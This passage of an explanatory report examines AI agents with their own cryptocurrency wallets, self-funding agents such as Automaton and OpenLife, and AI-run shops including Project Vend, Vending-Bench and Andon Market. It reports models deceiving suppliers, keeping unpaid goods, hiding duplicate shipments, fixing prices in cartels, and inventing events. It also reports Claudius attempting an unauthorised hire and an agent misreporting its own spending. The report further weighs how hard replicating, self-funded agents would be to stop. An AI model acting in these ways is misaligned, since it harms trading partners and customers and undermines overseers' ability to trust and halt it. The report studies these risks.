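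There is still little evidence for the gravest harms. Lobstar Wilde and AIxbt lost their own funds, and in neither case had people tried and failed to stop the agent. Marino and Juels cite Truth Terminal as the most famous agent of this type. Ayrey controlled its wallet, so the case shows how much money a bot's posts can attract but little about what a bot would do with money it controlled.

### Whether access is a dangerous capability

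AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that suggest a model could cause great harm. Marino and Juels argue that "the mere ability to access" cryptocurrency and smart contracts should count as one. They reason that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that acquiring it is almost the same as acquiring resources. Safety researchers already treat acquiring resources as a dangerous capability and a step towards self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running.

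The argument doesn't establish that access leads to acquisition. An agent with an empty wallet has access to cryptocurrency but has acquired nothing. It must still earn, steal or receive money to fill the wallet, and spend that money well to benefit from it. Lobstar Wilde, for example, had access to a fortune and gave it away by accident.

Access to a wallet is an affordance, meaning a resource in an agent's surroundings, whereas a capability belongs to the model itself. Suppose a company runs two copies of the same model and gives one of them a wallet with $10,000. Only that copy can rent servers, but both have the same skills. If access counted as a capability, emptying the wallet would make the model "less capable", and the company's test results would then mislead a customer who later gave it a wallet.

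Marino and Juels distinguish between agents given access by their developers and agents that learn to obtain it on their own. Their wording fits the second case better, because finding suitable software, creating a wallet and getting someone to pay into it are skills that evaluators can test for. They note that evaluations of self-replication already include setting up a bitcoin wallet. That step is easy because creating a key requires no one's permission, so passing it is little evidence that a model could obtain money.

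Marino and Juels's practical advice is still sound despite the criticism. They want developers to test every agent's ability to use cryptocurrency, including agents that aren't supposed to have any, and to test how an agent behaves with funds before giving it some. A developer can accept both recommendations and keep separate records of what the model can do and what a particular installation lets it access.

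### How hard an agent would be to stop

Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" as one danger of combining AI agents with decentralisation and cryptocurrency. Decentralisation means spreading a system over many independent computers so that no single operator can shut it down. An agent running on one company's server would not be unstoppable, even with its own wallet, because the company could switch it off.

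The survey makes only cautious claims about how likely such agents are. It calls for research into which threats are realistic and which countermeasures would work. It concludes that AI and cryptocurrency are "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration", and it discusses AI-powered rogue smart contracts under the heading "Future Risk". Juels is one of the survey's two editors, so it isn't an entirely independent second opinion.

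Its account of secure computing also explains why an unstoppable agent is hard to build. Sealed hardware can keep a secret and prove which program is running, but the owner of the building can still cut the power. A blockchain keeps running when some of its computers fail, but it does not keep secrets by itself, so an agent could not store its private key there. A builder would have to combine the two, for instance by running the agent on sealed machines in many places. Marino and Juels report that the agent framework ElizaOS and the blockchain network Oasis already let developers run agents on a decentralised network of sealed machines. People still own the machines in that network and expect payment for their use.

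#### Freezing stablecoins

A stablecoin's issuer can freeze an agent's coins without the agent's key or its host's cooperation. The coin is a smart contract, and issuers such as Circle and Tether have built in a list of blocked addresses. Once the issuer adds an agent's address, the agent can still sign transfers, but the contract rejects them. Marino and Juels note that the contracts also permit confiscation in some cases. The Funding Agent depends entirely on USDC, so a freeze would leave it with only the compute it had already paid for.

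To freeze an agent's stablecoins, the issuer first has to learn which address holds them, and an agent can create new addresses at no cost. The agent can also exchange its stablecoins beforehand for ether or bitcoin, which nobody can freeze in this way. But the prices of those currencies fluctuate, and Coinbase's agent wallet pays x402 sellers only in USDC, so the exchanged money would be less useful to the agent. Marino and Juels note that stablecoins are still popular with money launderers, which suggests that freezing is of limited use. Freezing also doesn't help the owner of an agent that has made a mistake, unless the issuer acts before the recipient moves the money.

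The issuer could also freeze stablecoins held by the imagined pyramid scheme's smart contract, because a contract has an address like any wallet. The issuer could not remove the contract or control any ether in it. Marino and Juels propose that developers build a kill switch into contracts that agents publish. An agent that intended fraud would leave the switch out, so the proposal would mainly limit damage from honest mistakes.

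#### Exchanges and hosts

Most people buy and sell cryptocurrency through exchanges that identify their customers. Marino and Juels regard these exchanges as the main places where authorities can intervene, and accept that such controls lessen the harms they describe. The controls matter most when money enters or leaves the cryptocurrency system. An agent that receives USDC from its users and pays its host in USDC might never use an exchange, and some exchanges enforce the rules poorly.

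The host is harder to avoid, and it can switch an agent off even if sealed hardware prevents it from looking inside. If the agent relied on an outside company for its language model, that company could cut it off too. An agent with enough money could rent a second machine before it lost the first, but it would need to find another host willing to take its money, then move its key or its funds there in time.

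Marino and Juels' other proposals would require a person to approve payments. A wallet can require two signatures, one from the agent and one from a human, and a stablecoin issuer could ask for proof of human approval before it processes an unusual transfer. Either safeguard would probably have stopped Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 tip. But both would also prevent the agent from paying unsupervised, which is the main reason to give it its own key, so they make most sense for large sums, whereas the payments that keep an agent's server running are usually small.

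## Automaton: an agent that must pay for its own servers

Automaton is an open-source program that gives an AI agent its own cryptocurrency wallet and stops the agent when the money runs out. Sigil Wen, a developer, released it in February 2026 through Conway Research. Wen also runs Conway Cloud, which sells servers and inference to agents for USDC. Wen calls each agent an "automaton". It has to earn the money for its servers, whereas the earlier Funding Agent could top up its virtual machine from donations.

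### From first start to an empty balance

When a person downloads and starts the program, it first creates an Ethereum wallet, according to *Automaton*, Conway Research's own description of the project. It obtains an access key from Conway by signing a message with the wallet's private key, so nobody has to choose a password or enter a card number. It then asks the person for a name, a first instruction (the "genesis prompt") and the address of the agent's creator. The agent then works in a loop in which the model reads its instructions, balance and history, picks an action such as running a command, and reads the result. A background program called the heartbeat checks the balance on a schedule while the agent is idle.

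The agent uses its USDC to buy credits from Conway, and it spends the credits on servers and models. According to Conway Research's release notes (*Releases*), these purchases range from $5 to $2,500 and are paid through x402. The program buys its first credits when it starts. Since version 0.2.1, if Conway refuses to create a server for lack of credit, the program also buys more and tries again. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) describes Conway Cloud as a marketplace with no customer account, identity check or human registration.

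The credit balance determines how the agent runs. With plenty of credit, it uses the most capable models and wakes often. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops nonessential tasks. In the third tier, "critical", it uses as little inference as possible and looks for "any path to revenue". It stops when the balance reaches zero. Conway Research doesn't give the dollar amounts at which the tiers change.

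These savings keep an automaton running longer but make it less capable. Bollinger and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which money makes an agent more capable. That loop also runs in reverse here, because an automaton gets its weakest model when it most needs to find a customer.

Conway Research also gives every automaton three laws, in order of priority. The first forbids harm, including fraud and theft, even if obeying it means the agent runs out of money. The second requires the agent to support itself through honest work. The third forbids it to deny what it is and gives its creator full rights to audit it, but tells it to guard its strategy against strangers. The software stops the agent from editing the laws, but making a language model follow them is harder. BestHub's *Automaton* reports that critics doubt an agent can truly understand and obey such rules. The critical tier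 would be the hardest test, because a nearly bankrupt agent is told to look for any revenue, and the quickest source may be dishonest.

An automaton with money to spare can replicate. It rents another server, puts money in a new wallet and writes a genesis prompt for the "child". Replication was buggy in the first release. Version 0.2.0 fixed a function that returned the parent's balance instead of the child's, and version 0.2.1 fixed replication tools that had acted on the parent's server. The program had also requested a server size that Conway didn't sell. On 17 February, ten days before the last of these fixes, Wen had announced an AI that replicates without a human.

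### What the creator can still do

Conway Research lists three commands the creator can use to check the agent's status, read its recent logs and send it money. None of them lets the creator approve a purchase or take money back. The creator can also inspect a record of every change the agent makes to its own code.

The creator's stronger powers come from control of the machine. A creator who runs an automaton on their own computer can end the program at any time, and could presumably copy the wallet's key, since the program keeps the wallet in a file. Conway has similar control over an automaton on a rented server.

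The first release included "configurable spending limits" and rules that check each action before the agent takes it. The release notes give no default amounts. The limits are part of a program that the agent can rewrite while it runs. The software blocks changes to the wallet and configuration files, so the limits should hold if they are stored in those files and the agent can't edit the code that enforces them. Coinbase's wallets avoid this problem because Coinbase checks each transfer on its own computers.

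### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to judge claims like Wen's. It defines a self-sovereign agent as one that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without continuing to need a person, and describes four levels on the way there.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and money from a sponsor | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its access |
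| 2. Self-funded | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down its server |
| 3. Replicating | Rent more servers and start copies of itself on them | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its strategy and code as conditions change | No single person or company |

Automaton has features from every level, including a wallet and the ability to replicate and edit its own code. But an agent reaches level 2 only when its income covers its costs. An automaton that runs on its creator's first deposit is still a level 1 agent, because its sponsor has paid in advance.

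At level 3, Qu and colleagues expect a family of agents to persist if new copies start faster than hosts remove old ones. If an agent starts three copies a week and hosts shut down two, the family grows. This works when hosts find the copies one at a time. If every copy rents from Conway, Conway could remove them all at once.

Each copy also adds its own rent. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) tested this with a simpler system of servers that share freely licensed videos and pay their rent in bitcoin. The servers follow fixed financial rules and don't need a language model. Every twelve hours, each server checks its funds. It extends its lease if less than 30 days remain, and starts a new server if it would still have about 90 days of rent afterwards. If it has less than two days left, it sends its remaining bitcoin to the richest server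 it has on record.

The researchers ran the real program on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace. Starting with €10,000, the fleet grew to 33 servers, and the money ran out on day 153. When the researchers added simulated income from users, between 40 and 80 servers kept running over 510 days.

The researchers also let each server inherit a slightly altered version of its parent's level of caution. Cautious servers kept more money in reserve before replicating. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they survived no better when income paused, and less cautious servers multiplied faster whenever money was plentiful. Conway Research says of its own agents that "selection pressure decides which lineages survive", and in this simulation selection favoured servers that took more financial risk.

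### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues write the threshold for level 2 as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the income the agent can expect over some period, such as a day. The costs on the right cover the same period:

- C_inf is inference, the price of running the model.
- C_tool is what the agent pays for outside services, such as web searches or data.
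- C_cloud is the rent for its server and storage.
- C_tx is the fees on cryptocurrency transfers.
- C_retry is money wasted on failed attempts, for example when the agent calls a service incorrectly and has to call it again.

An agent can meet this condition and still run out of money, because the condition only covers average income. Suppose an agent needs $18 a day and has one customer, who pays $540 at the end of each month. It breaks even on average, but if it starts with $100, it runs out of money on day six. A company could borrow or pay its suppliers late, but an automaton stops running when its balance reaches zero. Qu and colleagues therefore have the agent keep a reserve against bad luck and failures. The size of the reserve it needs depends on how irregular its income is.

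### How long $100 lasts

An agent with no income can keep running for the number of days given by its balance divided by its daily costs. The costs below use 2026 prices from several companies, and Conway's prices may differ.

Dedalus Labs charges about 4.5 cents an hour for a processor core and 1.5 cents for a gigabyte of memory, so a small server with one of each costs $1.44 a day before storage. A modest figure for inference is $15 a day, the allowance that kept a group of experimental agents running in *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026). Fifty web queries at one cent each add $0.50. Transfer fees are close to zero with x402. Failed attempts are the hardest cost to estimate, and the example assumes they add 10% to the spending on inference and tools, or $1.55. The total is $18.49 a day.

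| Type of agent | Inference per day | Total cost per day | $100 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server with no model | $0 | $1.44 | 69 days |
| Modest agent | $15 | $18.49 | 5.4 days |
| Low-cost model running nonstop | $24 | $28.39 | 3.5 days |
| Very active agent | $75 | $84.49 | 28 hours |

The third row uses a price of about a dollar an hour, which Qu and colleagues take from the developer of MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model. The last row uses Bollinger and colleagues' estimate for inference. Inference is by far the largest cost in every row with a model. Server rent matters mainly because it continues while the agent is idle.

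Automaton's lower tiers would make the money last somewhat longer. If the modest agent switched to a model that cost a quarter as much when it had $20 left, its daily costs would fall to $6.12 and the $100 would last 7.6 days instead of 5.4.

The modest agent has to earn at least $18.49 a day, or about $555 in a 30-day month, to keep running indefinitely. If it earns $10 a day, the $100 lasts nearly twelve days. Earning the full $18.49 through x402 would take about 336 sales a day at the 5.5-cent average that Jin and colleagues measured.

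Qu and colleagues cite one agent that reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, enough to run the modest agent if the income continued and writing the posts cost no more than its usual inference. The earnings figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's developer and doesn't deduct costs.

### Dependence on the host

Even an agent that earns a surplus needs a computer to run on, and whoever controls its server or accounts can disable it, however much money it has. Qu and colleagues call this the "choke point" of level 2. If an automaton has $50,000 in USDC in its wallet and its host switches off the server, the USDC stays at the same blockchain address, but the agent is no longer running and can't sign a transfer to rent another server.

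A standard automaton depends on Conway for more than the server. Conway issues its access key and registers it at startup, and the credits it buys are for Conway's services. Conway also decides which requests its servers accept. By late February 2026 it had stopped accepting requests to delete servers, so the developers changed Automaton's delete function to do nothing, and agents could no longer use it to close spare servers. Updates come from Conway's code repository, so whoever controls the repository can influence every agent that installs them.

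The program also has a local mode, which runs the agent on its creator's computer instead of a Conway server. Version 0.2.0 can use an OpenAI access key for inference and uses Conway only if no key is available. With this setup, the agent doesn't need Conway but depends on its creator and OpenAI.

An Automaton also depends on the companies that run its models. Conway Cloud offered Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5 at launch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each cut off access to their own model. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5, but a model that large needs several GPUs, and a single H100 costs about $95 a day at Daytona's on-demand price. An agent with a budget of $18 a day can't afford that, so it has to buy inference from somebody else.

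TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Wen describes loading credits for Conway's servers $1,000 at a time, seeing the agents use them up within minutes, and reaching the limit on personal credit cards. So the agents could buy servers without an identity check partly because Wen, whom the card companies had identified, was buying on their behalf. Reaching the card limit also suggests that the agents' payments did not yet cover the cost of the servers, though Wen may have had to pay before the agents' money arrived.

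Qu and colleagues accept that cloud companies and governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer, but argue that an agent could spread across several hosts and countries. OpenRouter already accepts cryptocurrency for inference, and a marketplace called SporeStack rents out servers for bitcoin. An agent that used both would no longer depend on any single company, but it would still need at least one host and one model provider willing to serve it. Qu and colleagues do not point to any agent that has done this while covering its own costs.

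### What happened to the agents

Wen told the interviewers that thousands of automatons were running. The evidence was that they kept contacting GitHub for updates. Such requests show that copies of the program were running, but not how many had customers, how many belonged to the same person or how many were spending anything but their creator's deposit. Christopher, writing three days after the launch, described Conway Cloud's ability to work at scale as "yet to be verified". About three months after its creation, the project had 4,524 stars on GitHub, according to SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*. A star works like a bookmark, so the number measures developers' interest.

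There is even less evidence about income. Wen mentioned prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and the sale of software subscriptions, but did not say which strategies worked. Wen thought profitable agents keep their methods secret, as human traders do. That could be true, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the claim. Wen expected most automatons to fail and a few to do very well, as with start-up companies.

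Claims about trading deserve particular caution. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of AI agents for cryptocurrency investment, found that the vast majority did not trade autonomously. TrueNorth, for example, suggests trades but needs the user's approval to carry them out.

*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post written in the name of an agent called Fortune Cat, is the most specific account of an automaton-like agent on Conway Cloud. It describes more than 230 hours of operation, or nearly ten days, with about $7.61 in credits left. That balance would pay for five days of the small server in the example above, or about ten hours of the modest agent. The reported run is longer than $100 would have kept the modest agent going, but without knowing the starting balance, we can't tell whether Fortune Cat earned money or just spent slowly.

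An agent's statements about its own finances can also be wrong. One OpenLife agent, sami, wrote on its blog samiopenlife that it had spent $2,370 and earned $50 in 79 days. The amounts Masumori and colleagues report for the same period total little more than $1,000. The $2,370 is exactly 79 times $30, the daily budget mentioned in the post, so sami may have multiplied its budget by the number of days instead of adding up its bills.

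OpenLife, a separate experiment with published results, tested the same idea. Beginning in March 2026, Masumori and colleagues ran six agents on models from several companies and told them to keep themselves going instead of giving them tasks. The starting balance was $600, and an agent that ran out of money would stop. None earned enough to continue, and since 9 May the agents have relied on an allowance of $15 a day from the researchers. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by sami, one of the agents. This was the first money an agent had earned outside any assigned task. At that price, the modest agent would have to sell four books a day to keep running.

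At first, the program woke the agent every five minutes, including dozens of times overnight, and each waking cost a few cents. Most of the daily budget went to waking the agent up only for it to go back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval.

Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and the internet. Websites asked for phone numbers and blocked automated users, and people still had to create the agents' accounts. The agents were also much worse at finding work that would support them than at doing assigned work. A wallet would not have solved either problem. The agents used models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

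It is unclear whether Automaton is still active. Its release notes list three versions between 20 and 27 February 2026 and none after that, though developers can keep changing a program without publishing a numbered release. There is no good public evidence that any automaton has covered its own costs for a sustained period, or that a population of them was still running in late 2026.

### Whether to build it in the open

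Wen presents the public release as a safety measure, arguing that people will build self-funding agents anyway and that it is better for them to do so where others can see what goes wrong. Wen told the interviewers that the agents might waste users' money or exploit the way online platforms pay for content.

Nader Dabit, a software executive in the cryptocurrency industry, defended the project on different grounds. According to Christopher, he argued that the field has always advanced through odd experiments that nobody understood at first.

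Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied to Wen on 19 February with "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his main objection, that it is harmful to lengthen the "feedback distance between humans and AIs". Without the quick complaints an assistant gets from its user, an agent that runs by itself can produce worthless material for weeks. Buterin thought this was already happening, and warned that with more powerful AI the same design would raise the risk of an irreversible disaster for humanity. COAI Research's *Position* treats Automaton as a case of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence to AI systems step by step.

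Open code only partly addresses these objections. Anyone can read how Automaton handles money, and outside developers found and fixed faults in it within days. But reading the code doesn't show what a particular agent is doing. Creators can audit their own agents, but the third law requires each agent to guard its strategy against manipulation by strangers, so the public sees very little of how agents behave.

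Publication also lets people remove the safeguards. The three laws are "immutable" for the agent, but a person who copies the code can delete them before starting it. OpenLife's researchers similarly modified OpenClaw, the open-source agent software they built on. They deleted its instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication or the acquisition of resources, because they wanted to study self-preservation. They monitored the agents and could halt any of them. They report no attempts to escape these controls or seize resources, though they don't consider this a guarantee of safety. Christopher would like to see Automaton tested in similar controlled settings.

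Buterin also objected that Automaton isn't sovereign, because it relies on OpenAI and Anthropic. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* reports his complaint that Wen was ignoring this need to trust central companies. The criticism is accurate, but it conflicts with Buterin's warning about disaster. OpenAI can cut off an automaton that relies on it. If Wen met the objection by moving the agents to downloadable models and scattered hosts, they would be more independent but also much harder to stop.

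## AI-run shops that start with a budget

A larger starting budget only gives a loss-making agent more time before it runs out of money, while a reliably profitable agent may need only enough to buy its first inventory. Since 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents run businesses, have put agents in charge of real and simulated shops. By September 2026, the best model had turned $500 into more than $15,000 in a simulation, while a real shop in San Francisco had used up $40,000 of its $100,000 budget.

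### The first shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic published the instructions with a placeholder where the opening balance would be.

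Claudius decided what to sell, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who messaged it on Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and change prices at the checkout. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop, and the instructions set an hourly fee for their physical work. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without making this apparent to Claudius, whose email tool couldn't send real emails. Claudius therefore chose what to buy with the shop's money, but people made the purchases.

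The shop lost money, and its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many tungsten cubes to resell for less than it had paid. An employee had jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others then asked for cubes too. Claudius quoted them prices without checking what the cubes cost.

Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up almost all of its customers. On a product that cost $10 and sold for $12, the discount would turn a $2 profit into a $1 loss. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It gave away some products, including a tungsten cube. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

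Claudius missed easy profits too. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It raised a price in response to demand only once, increasing the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

The agent did some parts of the job well. It quickly found suppliers of unusual products, began taking pre-orders when an employee suggested it, and refused orders for sensitive items. Anthropic blames many of the errors on a lack of good business tools. It also suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made the agent too willing to grant requests, a problem that was harder to fix than the missing tools.

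Claudius also invented events. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It recovered by itself, and Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. An independent business might not recover so easily if it dropped a good supplier over an imaginary conversation.

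### Better tools and an indulgent manager

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), lists the other changes. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each product, look up past orders, browse suppliers' websites and collect a customer's money before ordering. It still had no way to make payments, so it had to check with a person before every purchase.

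Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic presents the profits in charts and gives few exact amounts. One internal message lists the quarter's revenue so far as $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, and the amount remaining as $12,287.25. The correct remainder is $12,350.80.

An AI manager called Seymour Cash wrote that message. Anthropic had added Cash to pressure Claudius and stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of a sale. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money in spite of Cash. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses,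 so Cash was a poor check on Claudius.

Anthropic helped Claudius more by simply having it look up prices and delivery times before it answered a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. Another agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, and doing so became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them.

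People still had to stop the agents from making bad deals. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree in advance on a price for 400 pounds of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. Claudius also believed an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive.

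The results improved partly because Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. The system did worse when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters, who had not tired of this, test it in their newsroom. The machine started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish (Briefly, *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*). The reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

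### One simulated year with $500

Andon Labs built a simulated vending business, Vending-Bench, before the office shop opened. It later replaced the simulation with Vending-Bench 2, which draws on the company's experience with real machines. In the new version, suppliers may overcharge or deliver something other than what they promised. Deliveries can run late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds.

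In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates and orders by email, moves the goods from storage to the machine, and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

The machine's location costs $2 a day, or $730 over the year, which is more than the opening balance. A model that bought and sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days. Andon Labs ends the run early if a bankrupt model misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Otherwise the score is the bank balance after one year. Unsold stock doesn't count, so a model has a reason to sell it before the end.

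The table shows average results from September 2026. The figures for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 are averages of six runs per model, reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The other figures are averages of five runs per model.

| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the $500 start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
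| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 16 |

Opus 4.6 is the oldest model in the table. Briefly reports that when it came out in early 2026, it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models from late 2025. By September, the best score was almost twice that of Opus 4.6. The line Andon Labs fits through the record-setting models rises by $822 a month, or nearly $10,000 a year. However, the newer Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5.

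The best models work at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding cheaper suppliers. Claudius, by contrast, set prices for tungsten without finding out what it would cost to buy.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in the year, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by the AI research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of that.

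### Lies to suppliers and deals with rivals

Andon Labs tells the models that it will judge them solely on their final bank balance, and many of them cheat to raise it. In the September runs, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. In earlier runs, Opus 5 made up bids from other suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

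Models also deceive each other. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench, they run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and all three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and, after the others agreed, cut its own price to $2.14.

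Sol finished that contest with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead reports a winning $11,182 for Opus 5, but that was its average when it ran alone. Competition therefore reduced its balance by more than a third. GPT-6 Sol, a later model, made 27% less against two rivals in September than it did alone.

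Claude Fable 5 went furthest in fixing prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model formed cartels in nine of twelve runs of the company's other business simulations. In Vending-Bench, it planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

It is unclear how much of the models' earnings comes from cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and performed worse. However, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the arena without deceiving anyone, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*. All three models in the September runs deceived suppliers, but the best earned over $5,000 more than the worst, so much of the difference must have another cause.

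Models may also behave worse in a simulation than they would towards real people. A conference talk by Andon Labs (AI Engineer, 2026) shows Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". But a model that mistook a real shop for a test might treat real customers the same way.

The simulated balances probably overstate what the same conduct would earn a real business. Suppliers who don't get paid can stop delivering or sue, and price-fixing is illegal in the United States.

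### Andon Market's $100,000

Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, in charge of it. According to Slashdot, which quotes several news reports, Luna received a company credit card, internet access and $100,000. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. When a reporter from the news site SFGate visited about five months later, $60,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

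That is a loss of about $8,000 a month. At that rate, the remaining money would run out around spring 2027, long before the lease ends. It could last longer, because a new shop has some one-time costs.

When SFGate's reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon, there were no other customers. The shop stocked board games, soap dispensers and random paperbacks. To buy a can of soda, the reporter had to pick up a telephone and order it from Luna, although a clerk was standing at the counter. The shop therefore pays for inference on a sale its clerk could handle alone.

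Luna tracks deliveries and deals with suppliers, while the staff do the physical work. One clerk, Felix, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Luna repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asks someone to remove it. Felix still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when employees need time off.

Luna has also had trouble managing people who can spend the shop's money. It recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and had charged snacks to the shop's credit card. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

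Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. Distill Intelligence reports that an agent called Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor (a few thousand dollars) in sales. It doesn't give Mona's costs, and Mona lost money on one event in exchange for publicity, so the sales don't show whether the business was profitable.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that an agent is very good at a single task but "gets a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. He nevertheless estimated that AI could already run a vending machine business and would be able to run something like Walmart in two years. Andon Market's results give little support to the Walmart estimate. Petersson also has a commercial interest in these estimates, since Andon Labs has begun offering Pion, a platform on which agents with access to email, phones and bank accounts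 run companies.

### Costs and help outside the accounts

Each test leaves out something that an independent business would have to find or pay for, so none of these balances is the profit of such a business.

| Test | Customers | Help from people | Cost of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Anthropic's own employees, and later reporters | Buying, restocking and undoing bad deals | The published instructions mention no charge |
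| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated | None during the run | Andon Labs reports the real cost separately |
| Andon Market | The public | Serving, stocking and approving decisions | Far above revenue |

Charging for inference could change the simulated results considerably. Andon Labs says a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens during the year. Bollinger and colleagues' estimate of $75 for 5 million tokens is $15 per million, so this output would cost $900 to $1,500. That is at least $400 more than the starting balance, before counting the text the model reads. GPT-6 Astra could pay for inference from its earnings, but only once it was making sales. Without sales, an agent that paid daily for inference as well as the $2 daily fee would use up its $500 in 82 to 112 days instead of 250.

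The simulation may already charge the model for its output. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the model's instructions mention a price of $100 per million output tokens. At that price, a full year's output would cost $6,000 to $10,000. Andon Labs' summary of the rules doesn't mention this charge, so it is unclear whether it has been deducted from the published balances.

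The need to find customers is probably a more important omission. In Vending-Bench, demand depends on prices and weather, and buyers turn up without any effort by the agent. Anthropic's employees came to Claudius partly because haggling with an AI was entertaining. Luna has to attract strangers and has mostly failed, despite a good location. The OpenLife agents also struggled to find paying work.

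Help from staff hides other costs. If an employee had not known about the law on onion contracts, Anthropic's shop might have had to pay a lawyer. Claudius also didn't negotiate the space for its machines in New York and London. Anthropic provided it, along with the customers, and its staff there looked after the fridges.

### What a starting sum is worth

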